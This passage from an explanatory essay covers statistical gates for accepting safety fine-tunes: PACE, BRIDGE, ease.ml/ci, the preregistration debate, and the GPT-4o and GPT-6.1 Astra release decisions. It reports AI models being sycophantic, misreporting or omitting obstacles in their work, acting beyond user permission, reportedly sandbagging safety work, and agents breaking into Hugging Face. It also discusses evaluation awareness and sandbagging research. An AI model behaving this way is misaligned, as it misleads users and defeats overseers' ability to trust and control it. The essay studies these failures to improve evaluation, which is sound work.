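Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the margin from the data. The gain must exceed s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two models. In the invented example, where the candidate fixes 30 of the incumbent's failures and adds 10 of its own, s is 0.31 and the margin is 1.6 points, so the five-point gain passes easily. The rule amounts to a paired test with a false-positive rate of roughly 15%. Blum and Hardt call it heuristic because later candidates depend on the data and nothing corrects for the number of tests. It is reasonable for deciding what to reveal, but too lenient to be the only test for deciding which model to keep.

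In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true ones. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. Contestants had hardly overfitted, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm but not how well it protects against overfitting. The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Engineers who submit separately and then compare notes would create the same problem.

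### How large a reused test has to be

A gate needs to release even less information than a leaderboard, because "pass" or "fail" is enough. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) worked out how this affects the size of the test set. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change to a piece of software, and their system, ease.ml/ci, does this for successive versions of a model. A team can set conditions on the accuracy of the new and old models and on the share of predictions that differ between them. For example, it might require a gain of two points in accuracy, measured to within one point, with 99.99% reliability. If the result is too uncertain to show whether the condition is met, the system follows the team's earlier choice to avoid either false passes or false failures.

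After H versions, there are at most 2^H possible sequences of passes and failures. If the developers' next model depends only on that sequence, the team can cover every possibility by dividing its allowed error probability δ by 2^H. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of 2^H, so measuring one model's accuracy to within ε takes (H·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²) items. With H = 32, reusing the same items adds about 22 to the numerator.

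The table gives the number of test items for 32 versions, with an error of at most one point and 99.99% reliability.

| What the developers learn | Accuracy of one model | Gain over the old model | Gain, if at most 10% of predictions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing while the test is in use | 63,381 | 267,385 | about 29,000 |
| Pass or fail after each version | 156,956 | 641,684 | about 67,000 |

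Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the developers hear about every failure, but the test set is retired after the first pass. Every answer before that pass is "fail", so there is only one possible history and the smaller numbers in the first row are enough. The test set may last only a few versions, though. The system alerts the team when a new one is needed, and the developers can use the old one for training and tuning.

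The last column is smaller because only discordant items affect the measured gain. For the same reason, people need to label only those items, about 2,188 per version here. This reduction in labeling is harder to achieve with chat models. Two models rarely answer a prompt in the same words, so the team has to judge both answers to find out whether the verdicts differ. It could have a cheap judge find the disagreements and ask people to check only those, but it would miss prompts on which the cheap judge wrongly gave both models the same verdict.

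Few safety teams need one-point precision. With the same formula, 95% confidence, a margin of five points and one discordant prompt in ten, as in the invented example, a single comparison takes about 405 prompts. A test for 32 candidates takes about 730 prompts if the developers get no feedback between candidates, and 2,460 if they learn whether each one passed. Writing fresh prompts for each of the 32 candidates would take about 23,000. A team that can't collect fresh data every time can therefore reuse one test if it is about six times as large as a test for a single comparison.

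That holds only if the developers learn nothing beyond pass or fail. Safety teams usually want to read the failed answers, which tell them far more than one bit. A team that reads them should treat the prompts that produced them as development data and keep other prompts for the gate.

By this calculation, the interval around the five-point gain on 400 prompts in the invented example just includes zero. The inequalities are conservative because they hold for a wide range of distributions. A test designed for pairs with a winner and a loser can give much stronger evidence from the same 40 discordant prompts.

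### Betting on the discordant pairs

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a June preprint, proposes such a test for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. These agents usually keep any change that raises their score on a small set of problems. The test, Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, works as follows for a safety fine-tune.

The team gives both models the same prompts in random order and drops ties, where both models succeed or both fail. A win is a prompt that only the candidate handles properly, and a loss is one that only the incumbent does. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on a win each time, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The team accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the incumbent if the prompts run out first.

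If the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss. The average multiplier is then at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, such wealth, starting at 1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This is because gamblers who start with 1, play a fair game and stop on reaching 20 can't end with more than 1 on average, so at most one in 20 of them can get there. The limit applies to the whole sequence, so the team may check the results after every prompt and stop when it likes. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, as simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed.

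Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6 and 1.5⁷ is only 17.1. If every pair in the invented example were played, 30 wins and 10 losses would bring wealth to 1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 187. The team would probably stop well before that, because at a 75% win rate wealth reaches 20 after roughly 23 discordant pairs, which is about 230 of the 400 prompts.

Being able to stop early weakens the evidence somewhat. A final wealth of 187 corresponds to a false-positive probability of at most 1/187, or 0.5%. An exact test on all 40 pairs, with the number of prompts fixed beforehand, gives 0.1%.

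Random changes in the verdicts, like those Larsen found between repeated runs, don't make false acceptance more likely, because they favour each model equally often. But they make real gains harder to detect. When the team bets half its wealth on each discordant pair, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of those pairs. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement but will usually fail. A smaller bet would give it a better chance of passing, but the team has to choose the bet size before seeing the results.

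### What happened in the PACE experiments

ZayxShawn tested the rule on three small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another language model proposed edits to the models' instructions for solving school mathematics problems. Each acceptance decision used the same 40 problems. A separate set of 120 audit problems, which the rule never used, showed whether an accepted edit had really helped.

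In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain, and ran each rule with five seeds. The smallest model couldn't solve the problems even without it, so this experiment used only the other two. The second experiment used three seeds and had no planted gain. Its models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which made the scores noisier. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems stayed the same or fell.

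| Experiment | Model | Keep if the score rises: accepted per run, share false | PACE: accepted per run, share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5B | 3.4, 42% | 1.0, 0% |
| Planted gain | 3B | 3.0, 30% | 1.0, 0% |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | 20.7, 82% | 0.3, 33% |
| No planted gain | 1.5B | 15.3, 72% | 0.3, 33% |
| No planted gain | 3B | 13.3, 100% | 0.0, none accepted |

PACE found the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. The 33% figures are weak evidence, because an average of 0.3 acceptances over three runs means only one acceptance. Under the usual rule, the needless edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. The larger models lost either nothing or less than the variation between seeds.

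The experiments are stronger evidence against the usual rule than for PACE in particular. In the first, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems also accepted only the planted improvement and achieved the same gain. PACE did use about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule, because it stopped early. The planted gain was also very large, at 57 points for the 1.5B model. When ZayxShawn planted a gain of about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them. A typical safety gain is smaller still. If a candidate differs from the incumbent on one prompt in ten, 40 prompts will contain about four discordant pairs, and even if the candidate wins all four, the wealth reaches only 5.

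The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so a team that tests 100 useless candidates can expect to accept up to five. ZayxShawn acknowledges this, and argues that a correction for the whole run was so cautious that it sometimes missed the planted improvement. The limit on each decision doesn't by itself show whether a team will have better models after a long run, which has to be tested separately.

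The limit also assumes that the choice of candidate didn't depend on the test prompts. If a team scores 16 useless checkpoints on its 400 prompts and runs PACE on the best one with the same prompts, some of the early wins will be the ones that got the checkpoint chosen. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 16 would pass can be as high as 56%. If the list of candidates is fixed in advance, the team can correct for this by multiplying the required wealth by the number of candidates. The final wealth of 187 in the example would clear the 180 required for nine candidates, but not the 320 required for 16.

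Such a correction doesn't work if the team used results from the same prompts to design the next candidate. ZayxShawn's experiments reused the same 40 problems in every round, so the theorem doesn't cover the run as a whole. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question, and the audits found few false acceptances. A team that wants the theorem's guarantee needs fresh prompts for each new candidate.

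Winning on harmful prompts also doesn't show how the candidate handles harmless ones. In the invented example, the candidate wrongly refuses 18 harmless prompts that the incumbent answered, and answers 8 that the incumbent wrongly refused. A team could reverse the bet to test whether over-refusal has become worse, but the wealth would end at 5.8, well short of 20. The 26 discordant pairs aren't enough to establish an increase, but they don't show that over-refusal is unchanged either. A gate therefore still needs its non-inferiority margin, and combining several conditions creates further statistical problems.

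### Choosing and judging with the same data

A held-out set is the safest way to judge the best of 16 checkpoints, but each decision then uses only part of the data. *Cross-fitting* uses every item for both choosing and judging, though never both for the same choice. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, preprint, October 2026) builds an acceptance gate on cross-fitting. The study updates classifiers for tabular data such as health surveys and doesn't involve language models.

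BRIDGE splits 1,800 labelled examples into three groups of 600. It uses two of the groups to pick the best of 173 possible updates (the number differs for problems with more than two classes) and compares that update with the current model on the third. It repeats this until each group has been used once for the comparison, then pools the results. The update it picks may differ between rounds.

The gate then uses a bootstrap to allow for chance. It draws 1,800 results at random from the pooled results, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the gain. It does this 20,000 times. BRIDGE accepts if the 5th percentile of these gains is above a margin of 0.005, which is half a percentage point on most of the scores used. If the invented example is treated as a single candidate fixed in advance, the 5th percentile would be about 2.4 points, so the gate would accept.

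After accepting, BRIDGE selects an update again using all 1,800 examples and deploys it, so the deployed update may not be one it evaluated. The bootstrap also doesn't repeat the selection step. For these reasons, Sunaryono calls the 5th percentile a decision score rather than a confidence limit, and its error rate has to be measured in experiments.

Sunaryono wrote and hashed the design, the pass criterion and the rule for choosing seeds before the runs, but only in the project's own repository. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the old model on separate data reserved for scoring. The main requirement was that the 95% upper bound on the share of false improvements among accepted updates be below 10%. BRIDGE also had to accept at least five updates per 100 decisions, so a gate that rejected everything would have failed. The naive rule in the table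 accepts any update that raises the validation score.

| Data | False improvements, naive rule | False improvements, BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

BRIDGE met the criterion in all five collections. Only the synthetic tasks support a formal bound for new cases, because they were independent draws from one population. The bounds for the real datasets apply only to those datasets. On the synthetic tasks, BRIDGE accepted 475 updates, of which 8 were false improvements, giving an upper bound of 3.56% on the rate of false improvements. In a second batch of 1,400 tasks, 7 of the 462 accepted updates were false improvements.

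Simpler rules provide much of the benefit. A plain holdout had false-improvement rates of 1.3% or 3.2% on the 11 new datasets, depending on the split. BRIDGE's main advantage over the holdout was accepting 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates across the four main collections. When Sunaryono added the components to the naive rule one at a time, the bootstrap bound reduced false improvements most in four collections and tied with the margin in the clinical one. Cross-fitting alone was less effective.

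McNemar's test compares two classifiers by their discordant pairs, much as PACE does, but 34.8% of the updates it accepted on the synthetic tasks were false improvements, which is worse than the naive rule. Even with cross-fitting the figure was 26.0%, so selection can't be the whole explanation. The test also measured the wrong thing. It counts how many examples each model gets right, whereas Sunaryono scored the updates on weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, and an update can improve one of these measures while worsening the other.

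BRIDGE also rejects many useful updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted 59.5 updates that improved the model by more than the margin, and BRIDGE accepted 24.9. The naive rule accepted all 459 updates with a validation gain of at most one point and was wrong 164 times. BRIDGE accepted none of them, which avoided those errors but also turned down 295 real but mostly small improvements.

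The clinical result needs the most caution, though it looks the most impressive, with no false improvements among 1,199 accepted updates. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the naive rule's false improvements came from two of them, both American health surveys. With the source as the unit of analysis, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). The result also came from a second attempt, after an earlier run on the same tasks, scored on weighted F1, failed a check that left out one source at a time. Sunaryono then registered a new run with fresh seeds and different main scores, and describes it as a re-test, not independent confirmation.

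One of the new scores was net benefit, which in this study counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. Per 1,000 patients, the accepted updates correctly flagged 91 more and raised 197 more false alarms, so the total flagged went from 98 to 386. That is a clear improvement under the four-to-one weighting, but a clinic that could follow up only 100 of every 1,000 patients would have had good reason to keep the old model.

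## The case for leaving room for judgement

A clinic that turned down BRIDGE's update because it couldn't follow up 386 patients would be acting on a reason that wasn't in the acceptance rule. Defenders of expert judgement think this is normal. A rule can only cover what its writers thought to measure, and with language models, people often find out what they should have measured after a model has misbehaved.

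Much safety work is also exploratory. A team trying a new kind of training data may not know whether to expect fewer unsafe answers, different refusals or a change that no benchmark measures, so any threshold it sets in advance is partly a guess. People who know a model well can also still distrust it after it clears every threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Yet Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that a researcher who works on monitoring at OpenAI was very worried that the model was deliberately doing badly on safety work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, questions whether Astra is better aligned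 than Sol and argues that it could pass many of the published tests even without faking good behaviour. OpenAI itself lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, as a limit on what its results show. These doubts are unproven, but a gate built from OpenAI's scores would have passed the model whether or not they were right.

### Zeny and Socart

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) sets out the arguments for and against preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). It responds to a 2021 proposal by van Miltenburg and colleagues that NLP researchers register their studies and have reviewers check the plans. Much of the paper is a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doesn't.

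Zeny argues mainly that registration separates confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and tries to avoid false positives, from exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses and tries not to miss any. Registration also discourages researchers from searching for a dataset that supports their hypothesis, and it lets reviewers accept a study before anyone knows whether the result is negative. Early feedback becomes more useful as experiments on large models become more expensive.

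Socart replies that many projects begin with a wish to understand a model, not with a hypothesis. In 2019, for example, Pires and colleagues studied multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. They found that what it learned in one language carried over to others, even those in a different script, and carried over best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how they could have known beforehand that structure would matter, rather than, say, common ancestry. Zeny answers that they could have listed the possibilities in advance, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing.

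Zeny's answer is mostly sufficient for a keep-or-reject decision. A team can explore freely while it builds candidates, as in the two-phase template from Hofman and colleagues, and the later choice between one candidate and the incumbent is narrow enough to write a rule for. But the team may still have picked the wrong thing to measure, and calling the decision confirmatory doesn't help with that.

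Socart also defends researchers who change their hypothesis afterwards. Ann and Bob both expect a certain training technique to beat its three rivals, but on three datasets one of the rivals does better. Ann publishes that result, presenting it vaguely as what she had expected. Bob tries more datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Socart thinks Ann's freedom to change her hypothesis kept her from doing what Bob did. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to relabel a registered study as exploratory. A safety team could do the same. If a fine-tune meant to stop a model helping with fraud fails at that but seems to make it refuse weapons requests more reliably, the team can report the unexpected result as a lead and test it on fresh prompts, but can't count it as a pass.

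Two more of Socart's arguments are weaker for a fine-tune than for a research paper. Socart points out that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones, because one setting where a technique works is enough to show that it helps, while showing that it fails means ruling out every setting. A team that keeps the incumbent claims only that one set of weights didn't pass. Socart also fears that people who register a prediction will defend it and read the results in its favour. That is plausible, but the people who trained a candidate want it to succeed whether or not they register anything, and a locked protocol gives them fewer ways to act on that wish.

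The argument about risk is harder to answer. Stricter rules also exclude some good results, so Søgaard and colleagues think NLP can often tolerate mistakes, because other researchers soon correct them. They would require registration only for confirmatory work on applications with a low tolerance for risk, such as legal or medical decision support. In the dialogue, Socart asks whether someone detecting hate speech or someone sorting posts by topic should use the more predictable of two methods, and Zeny picks the person detecting hate speech.

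By that standard, most safety training experiments would not need pre-registration, but a decision to release the resulting model usually would. Other researchers can correct a mistaken paper before it does much damage, whereas people start relying on a released model immediately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of experts doubting a model that scored well is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update was released.

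OpenAI had four kinds of check. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed datasets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to each new model at length in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, a small share of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use.

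The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone, and launched it because users had responded well.

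The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many conversations had taken place before even this quick correction.

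A locked protocol based on the tests OpenAI was then using would very probably have let the update through, because nobody had written a test for the fault. Discretion didn't prevent the launch either. OpenAI was free to hold the update back, but people weighed the testers' doubts against favourable numbers and went with the numbers. In a blog post on 2 May, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests (Willison, 2025).

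The warning was also vaguer at the time than it looks now. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change of tone and style. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence.

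OpenAI now treats hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and it committed to blocking on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try models early in an optional "alpha" phase, and to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process. With those evaluations, the company could measure sycophancy in its next model instead of relying on impressions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* later claimed significant progress in minimising sycophancy.

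The update released a whole model, not an isolated safety fine-tune. It combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team that adds one adapter to an unchanged model has fewer possible causes to consider when a tester reports that something feels off, and it can undo the change more easily.

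### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later OpenAI made the opposite choice, again about a whole model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, that it would not. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, the model could finish more difficult tasks without human help than OpenAI's earlier models and wrote better.

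Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", which roughly means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between laziness and acting without permission, since a model that pushes harder to finish a job is also more likely to go beyond what the user authorised.

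OpenAI has said very little about the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar is "extremely high", with no number attached. The kinds of test were already public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, including a test with a broken search tool. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a score that a new model had to reach on any of these tests, or a limit on how much worse than its predecessor it could be.

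Without such a limit, outsiders can't easily compare this decision with others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, whose regressions were somewhat similar. Those regressions may have been much larger, or OpenAI may have become stricter after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Either would be a good reason, but the public record doesn't show which one applied.

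Comparing a model with its predecessor can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra had roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious flags in the coding simulation. If GPT-6.1 Astra had lost that whole improvement, its rate would have been about twice its predecessor's, but about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to sell earlier in the year.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports judgement less than it first appears to. With GPT-4o, some people had doubts even though the test results looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the tests, so a written gate with a limit on each kind of regression might have rejected it automatically. Someone still had to judge how much dishonesty or overreach was too much, and whether less laziness could make up for it, but OpenAI could have recorded both decisions before testing.

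### A veto that works in one direction

People who favour fixed rules can accept most of the argument from the GPT-4o case, but they would limit judgement to a veto written into the protocol. Named reviewers could reject a candidate that passed the gate, for reasons nobody foresaw, but could never accept one that failed. OpenAI made a similar promise to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the metrics are good. It did not promise to launch models that testers like but that fail the tests.

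Reviewers can be allowed to veto a candidate that passes the gate but not to rescue one that fails, because only rescues can raise the error rate. Suppose a candidate no better than the incumbent has a 5% chance of passing. A veto can't raise its chance of acceptance, however biased the reviewers are and whatever they have seen. But if the reviewers veto nothing and rescue one in ten of such candidates that fail, the chance of acceptance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. Nobody can state that figure in advance, because it depends on how persuadable the reviewers are. With a veto alone, the team can promise a rate of at most 5% without knowing anything about the reviewers.

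That promise limits how often useless candidates get through, but not what share of the accepted candidates are useless. If a gate passes 80 of 100 better candidates and 5 of 100 useless ones, about 6% of the accepted candidates are useless. If the reviewers find cautious models irritating and veto half of the 80 but none of the 5, the share rises to 11%. Reviewers who know the scores may also go easier on a candidate that did very well partly by luck, which brings back the winner's curse. It's safer for reviewers to record their verdict before they learn the gate's result.

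Vetoes also reject sound candidates. Suppose 100 candidates have passed the gate, and 10 of them have a serious fault that it doesn't measure, like the one in the GPT-4o update. Reviewers veto 6 of these 10, but also 18 of the 90 sound ones. The share of faulty models among those kept falls from 10% to about 5%, but three quarters of the vetoes are mistakes. At these rates, vetoes are worthwhile only if keeping one faulty model does more than three times as much harm as losing one sound model. These numbers are invented, and neither OpenAI case provides real ones.

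Vetoing a sound safety fine-tune leaves users with a less safe model for longer, whereas withholding GPT-6.1 Astra mainly delayed a more capable product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap before GPT-6.2 Astra at nearly two months, though measured from the planned October release it was between two and seven weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI meant to find the cause of the problems and keep the same base model for later versions, so not all the work was thrown away.

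Reviewers will tend to veto too often, because a bad release is much more visible than a good model that was never released. A protocol can counter this by requiring a written reason within a few days and a test for the suspected fault before the next candidate arrives. The team can also run these tests on the vetoed models to learn how often its reviewers are right. However, these requirements don't make reviewers willing to use a veto. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off might not have stopped the launch even if OpenAI had let them.

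A veto does not help when the gate wrongly fails a good candidate, for instance because the judge mislabelled a whole category of prompts. Defenders of judgement would let an expert accept the candidate anyway. Under the one-way rule, the team has to correct the measure and test again on fresh prompts, which in the invented example means writing another 800. That extra work is reasonable for an ordinary update, but it takes too long when the model in use is doing harm. A protocol can provide for such emergencies by always letting the team return to an earlier version that has already passed, as OpenAI returned to the previous GPT-4o, without running the gate again.

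## What a safety fine-tune should have to pass

How often a gate rejects a good candidate depends on what the team includes in it. The gate can use a single headline score or require the candidate to meet every condition on a list. The team also has to decide whether lost usefulness is grounds for rejection or is only reported alongside the verdict.

### One score or several conditions

A single score is convenient, and a team that has committed to one can't switch to whichever measure turned out best. Technology companies call such scores overall evaluation criteria and use them to compare two versions of an app. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify decides which changes to release. They point out that a good single score takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that a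 complicated formula is hard to interpret.

The hardest part of scoring a safety fine-tune is deciding how much weight to give harmful compliance relative to over-refusal. Let the score be w times the fall in harmful compliance, minus the rise in over-refusal. In the invented example, compliance fell by 5 points and over-refusal rose by 2.5. With w = 1, the net gain is 2.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, too uncertain to count as an improvement. With w = 2, the net gain is 7.5 points with a standard error of 3.4, and the candidate passes a 5% significance test. The verdict changes at a w of about 1.3, and the data don't show whether 1.2 or 1.4 is the right value.

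With a single score, a large enough gain can also offset any loss. The adapter that López-Ávila and colleagues called a blunt refusal machine cut unsafe answers by 26 points and raised refusals of safe prompts by 72. A team that treated one unsafe answer as being as bad as three refusals of safe prompts would have counted 78 points of benefit against 72 of harm and kept the adapter.

Spotify's rule instead requires at least one *success metric* to improve and every *guardrail metric* to stay within its non-inferiority margin. No metric may get significantly worse, and the experiment must pass checks, such as whether users were split between the two versions in the intended proportions. In a safety fine-tune, harmful compliance would be the success metric and over-refusal a guardrail.

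The team still has to weigh safety against usefulness when it sets the margin, so it needs to know roughly what users ask. Suppose users send 20 harmless but sensitive prompts for every harmful one. For every 100 harmful prompts, the candidate in the example prevents 5 harmful answers but wrongly refuses 50 more of the 2,000 harmless prompts. A team that wouldn't accept ten more wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer should set a margin below 2.5 points.

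### The invented example at the gate

The sample protocol for the invented example required compliance to fall by at least 3 points and over-refusal to rise by no more than 3 points. The measured changes meet both limits. But that entry leaves unclear whether the limits apply to the measured scores or to the true rates, and this determines whether the candidate passes.

If b of n prompts changed in one direction and c in the other, the standard error of the difference is √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n]. For harmful compliance, b is 30, c is 10 and n is 400, which gives 1.56 points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about 1.9 to 8.1 points. The candidate passes if the gate requires only a real improvement, because the interval excludes zero. A gate that required proof of a 3-point gain would reject the candidate on this measure alone, because the interval extends below 3 points.

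For over-refusal, the team uses a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the candidate is worse by at least the full margin unless the data rule that out. An ordinary test would assume that the two models are equal. With 18 new refusals and 8 fixed ones, the measured rise is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.27 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is 2.5 + 1.645 × 1.27, or about 4.6 points. That is above the 3-point margin, so the candidate fails the gate even though the measured rise is inside the margin.

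A gate based only on the measured rise in over-refusal would be lenient. A candidate that truly raised over-refusal by 3 points would pass about half the time, and one that raised it by 4 points would pass more than a fifth of the time.

A larger test would narrow the uncertainty, but the team would need about 7,000 harmless prompts for a measured rise of 2.5 points to pass. Even then, a candidate whose true rise was 2.5 points would pass only half the time, because half of such tests would measure a larger rise. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 16,000 prompts, because 2.5 is only half a point below the 3-point margin. A candidate that didn't increase over-refusal at all would need only about 450 prompts for the same 80% chance. Training a candidate that refuses fewer harmless prompts is therefore usually more practical than writing thousands of prompts. A margin of 5 points would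 have let this candidate through, but choosing that margin after seeing 4.6 would be post-hoc selection.

Spotify's rule also includes a *deterioration test*, which blocks a change if there is significant evidence that a metric got worse. In the invented example, the betting test from PACE found too little evidence of a rise in over-refusal. An exact test with the sample size fixed in advance gives a one-sided p-value of 0.038, which is significant at the 5% level. But Spotify divides the allowed error among all the metrics it checks. With two metrics, each is tested at the 2.5% level, so the deterioration test doesn't block the candidate.

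A safety team should be careful about copying the deterioration test. With 7,000 prompts and the same rates, the candidate would pass the non-inferiority test, but the rise would be eight standard errors above zero, so the deterioration test would reject it. A team that has decided to tolerate a 3-point rise in over-refusal would contradict itself by also rejecting any rise it can detect. Spotify plans its tests assuming that a change won't affect the guardrail metrics. That is plausible for podcast listening when the change is to the music player, but safety training often does increase refusals.

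### What each extra gate costs

A gate that requires a candidate to pass every test doesn't need the correction usually made for running several tests, which is there because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a candidate raises over-refusal by more than the margin. It will pass the over-refusal test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other tests too can only lower its chance of being accepted.

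The team needs the multiple-testing correction only where the candidate has several ways to succeed. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an experiment with two success metrics, either of which is enough, and ten guardrails. Dividing a 5% significance level by all twelve metrics would mean testing each at 0.4%, but the team needs to divide only by the two success metrics, which gives 2.5%. Drug regulators reason in the same way about trials in which a drug must work on two outcomes. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the American guidance, these trials require no adjustment because success on both outcomes is necessary.

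Each test should keep its 5% limit on wrongly passing a candidate, even though a candidate has to pass both. If the errors are independent, a candidate that deserves to fail both tests passes both only 0.25% of the time. The team could loosen each limit to 22% and still keep that figure at about 5%, but that figure covers only candidates that are bad on both measures. A candidate that is much safer but refuses far too much would then pass the safety test almost every time and the refusal test up to 22% of the time. Safety training tends to produce this kind of failure.

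A model can improve on a success metric and still do damage by refusing three quarters of safe prompts. Schultzberg overlooks this case when he argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does no damage if the change really improves a success metric, because releasing it was correct anyway. His conclusion that guardrails need no correction still holds, because each guardrail keeps its own 5% limit.

Requiring a candidate to pass every test makes good candidates fail more often. The *power* of a test is the chance that it passes a candidate that deserves to pass. If four independent tests each have 80% power, a good candidate passes all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With ten tests, the figure is below 11%. Real tests often overlap, so the loss may be smaller, and if the four tests always agreed, the figure would stay at 80%. The FDA, the American drug regulator, similarly warns that requiring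 a trial to succeed on two outcomes reduces the risk of approving a useless drug but can miss a beneficial one.

To keep overall power at 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed 20% miss rate among the tests. With four tests, each may miss 5% of good candidates, so each needs 95% power, which takes about 75% more prompts per test. A team that can't run that many prompts should drop the conditions it cares least about, since an underpowered condition mostly adds random rejections.

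### Four diagnostics for a safer fine-tune

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) set a much stricter standard in *Acceptance Cards*, a preprint from May. The standard has four conditions and applies to claims that a training method makes fine-tuning safer. They define the danger narrowly, as a difference that fine-tuning can create between how a model behaves when a prompt looks like a test and how it behaves in ordinary use. They call this difference the *installed gap*. Their main example is *sandbagging*, in which the model does worse on multiple-choice questions when it appears to be under evaluation.

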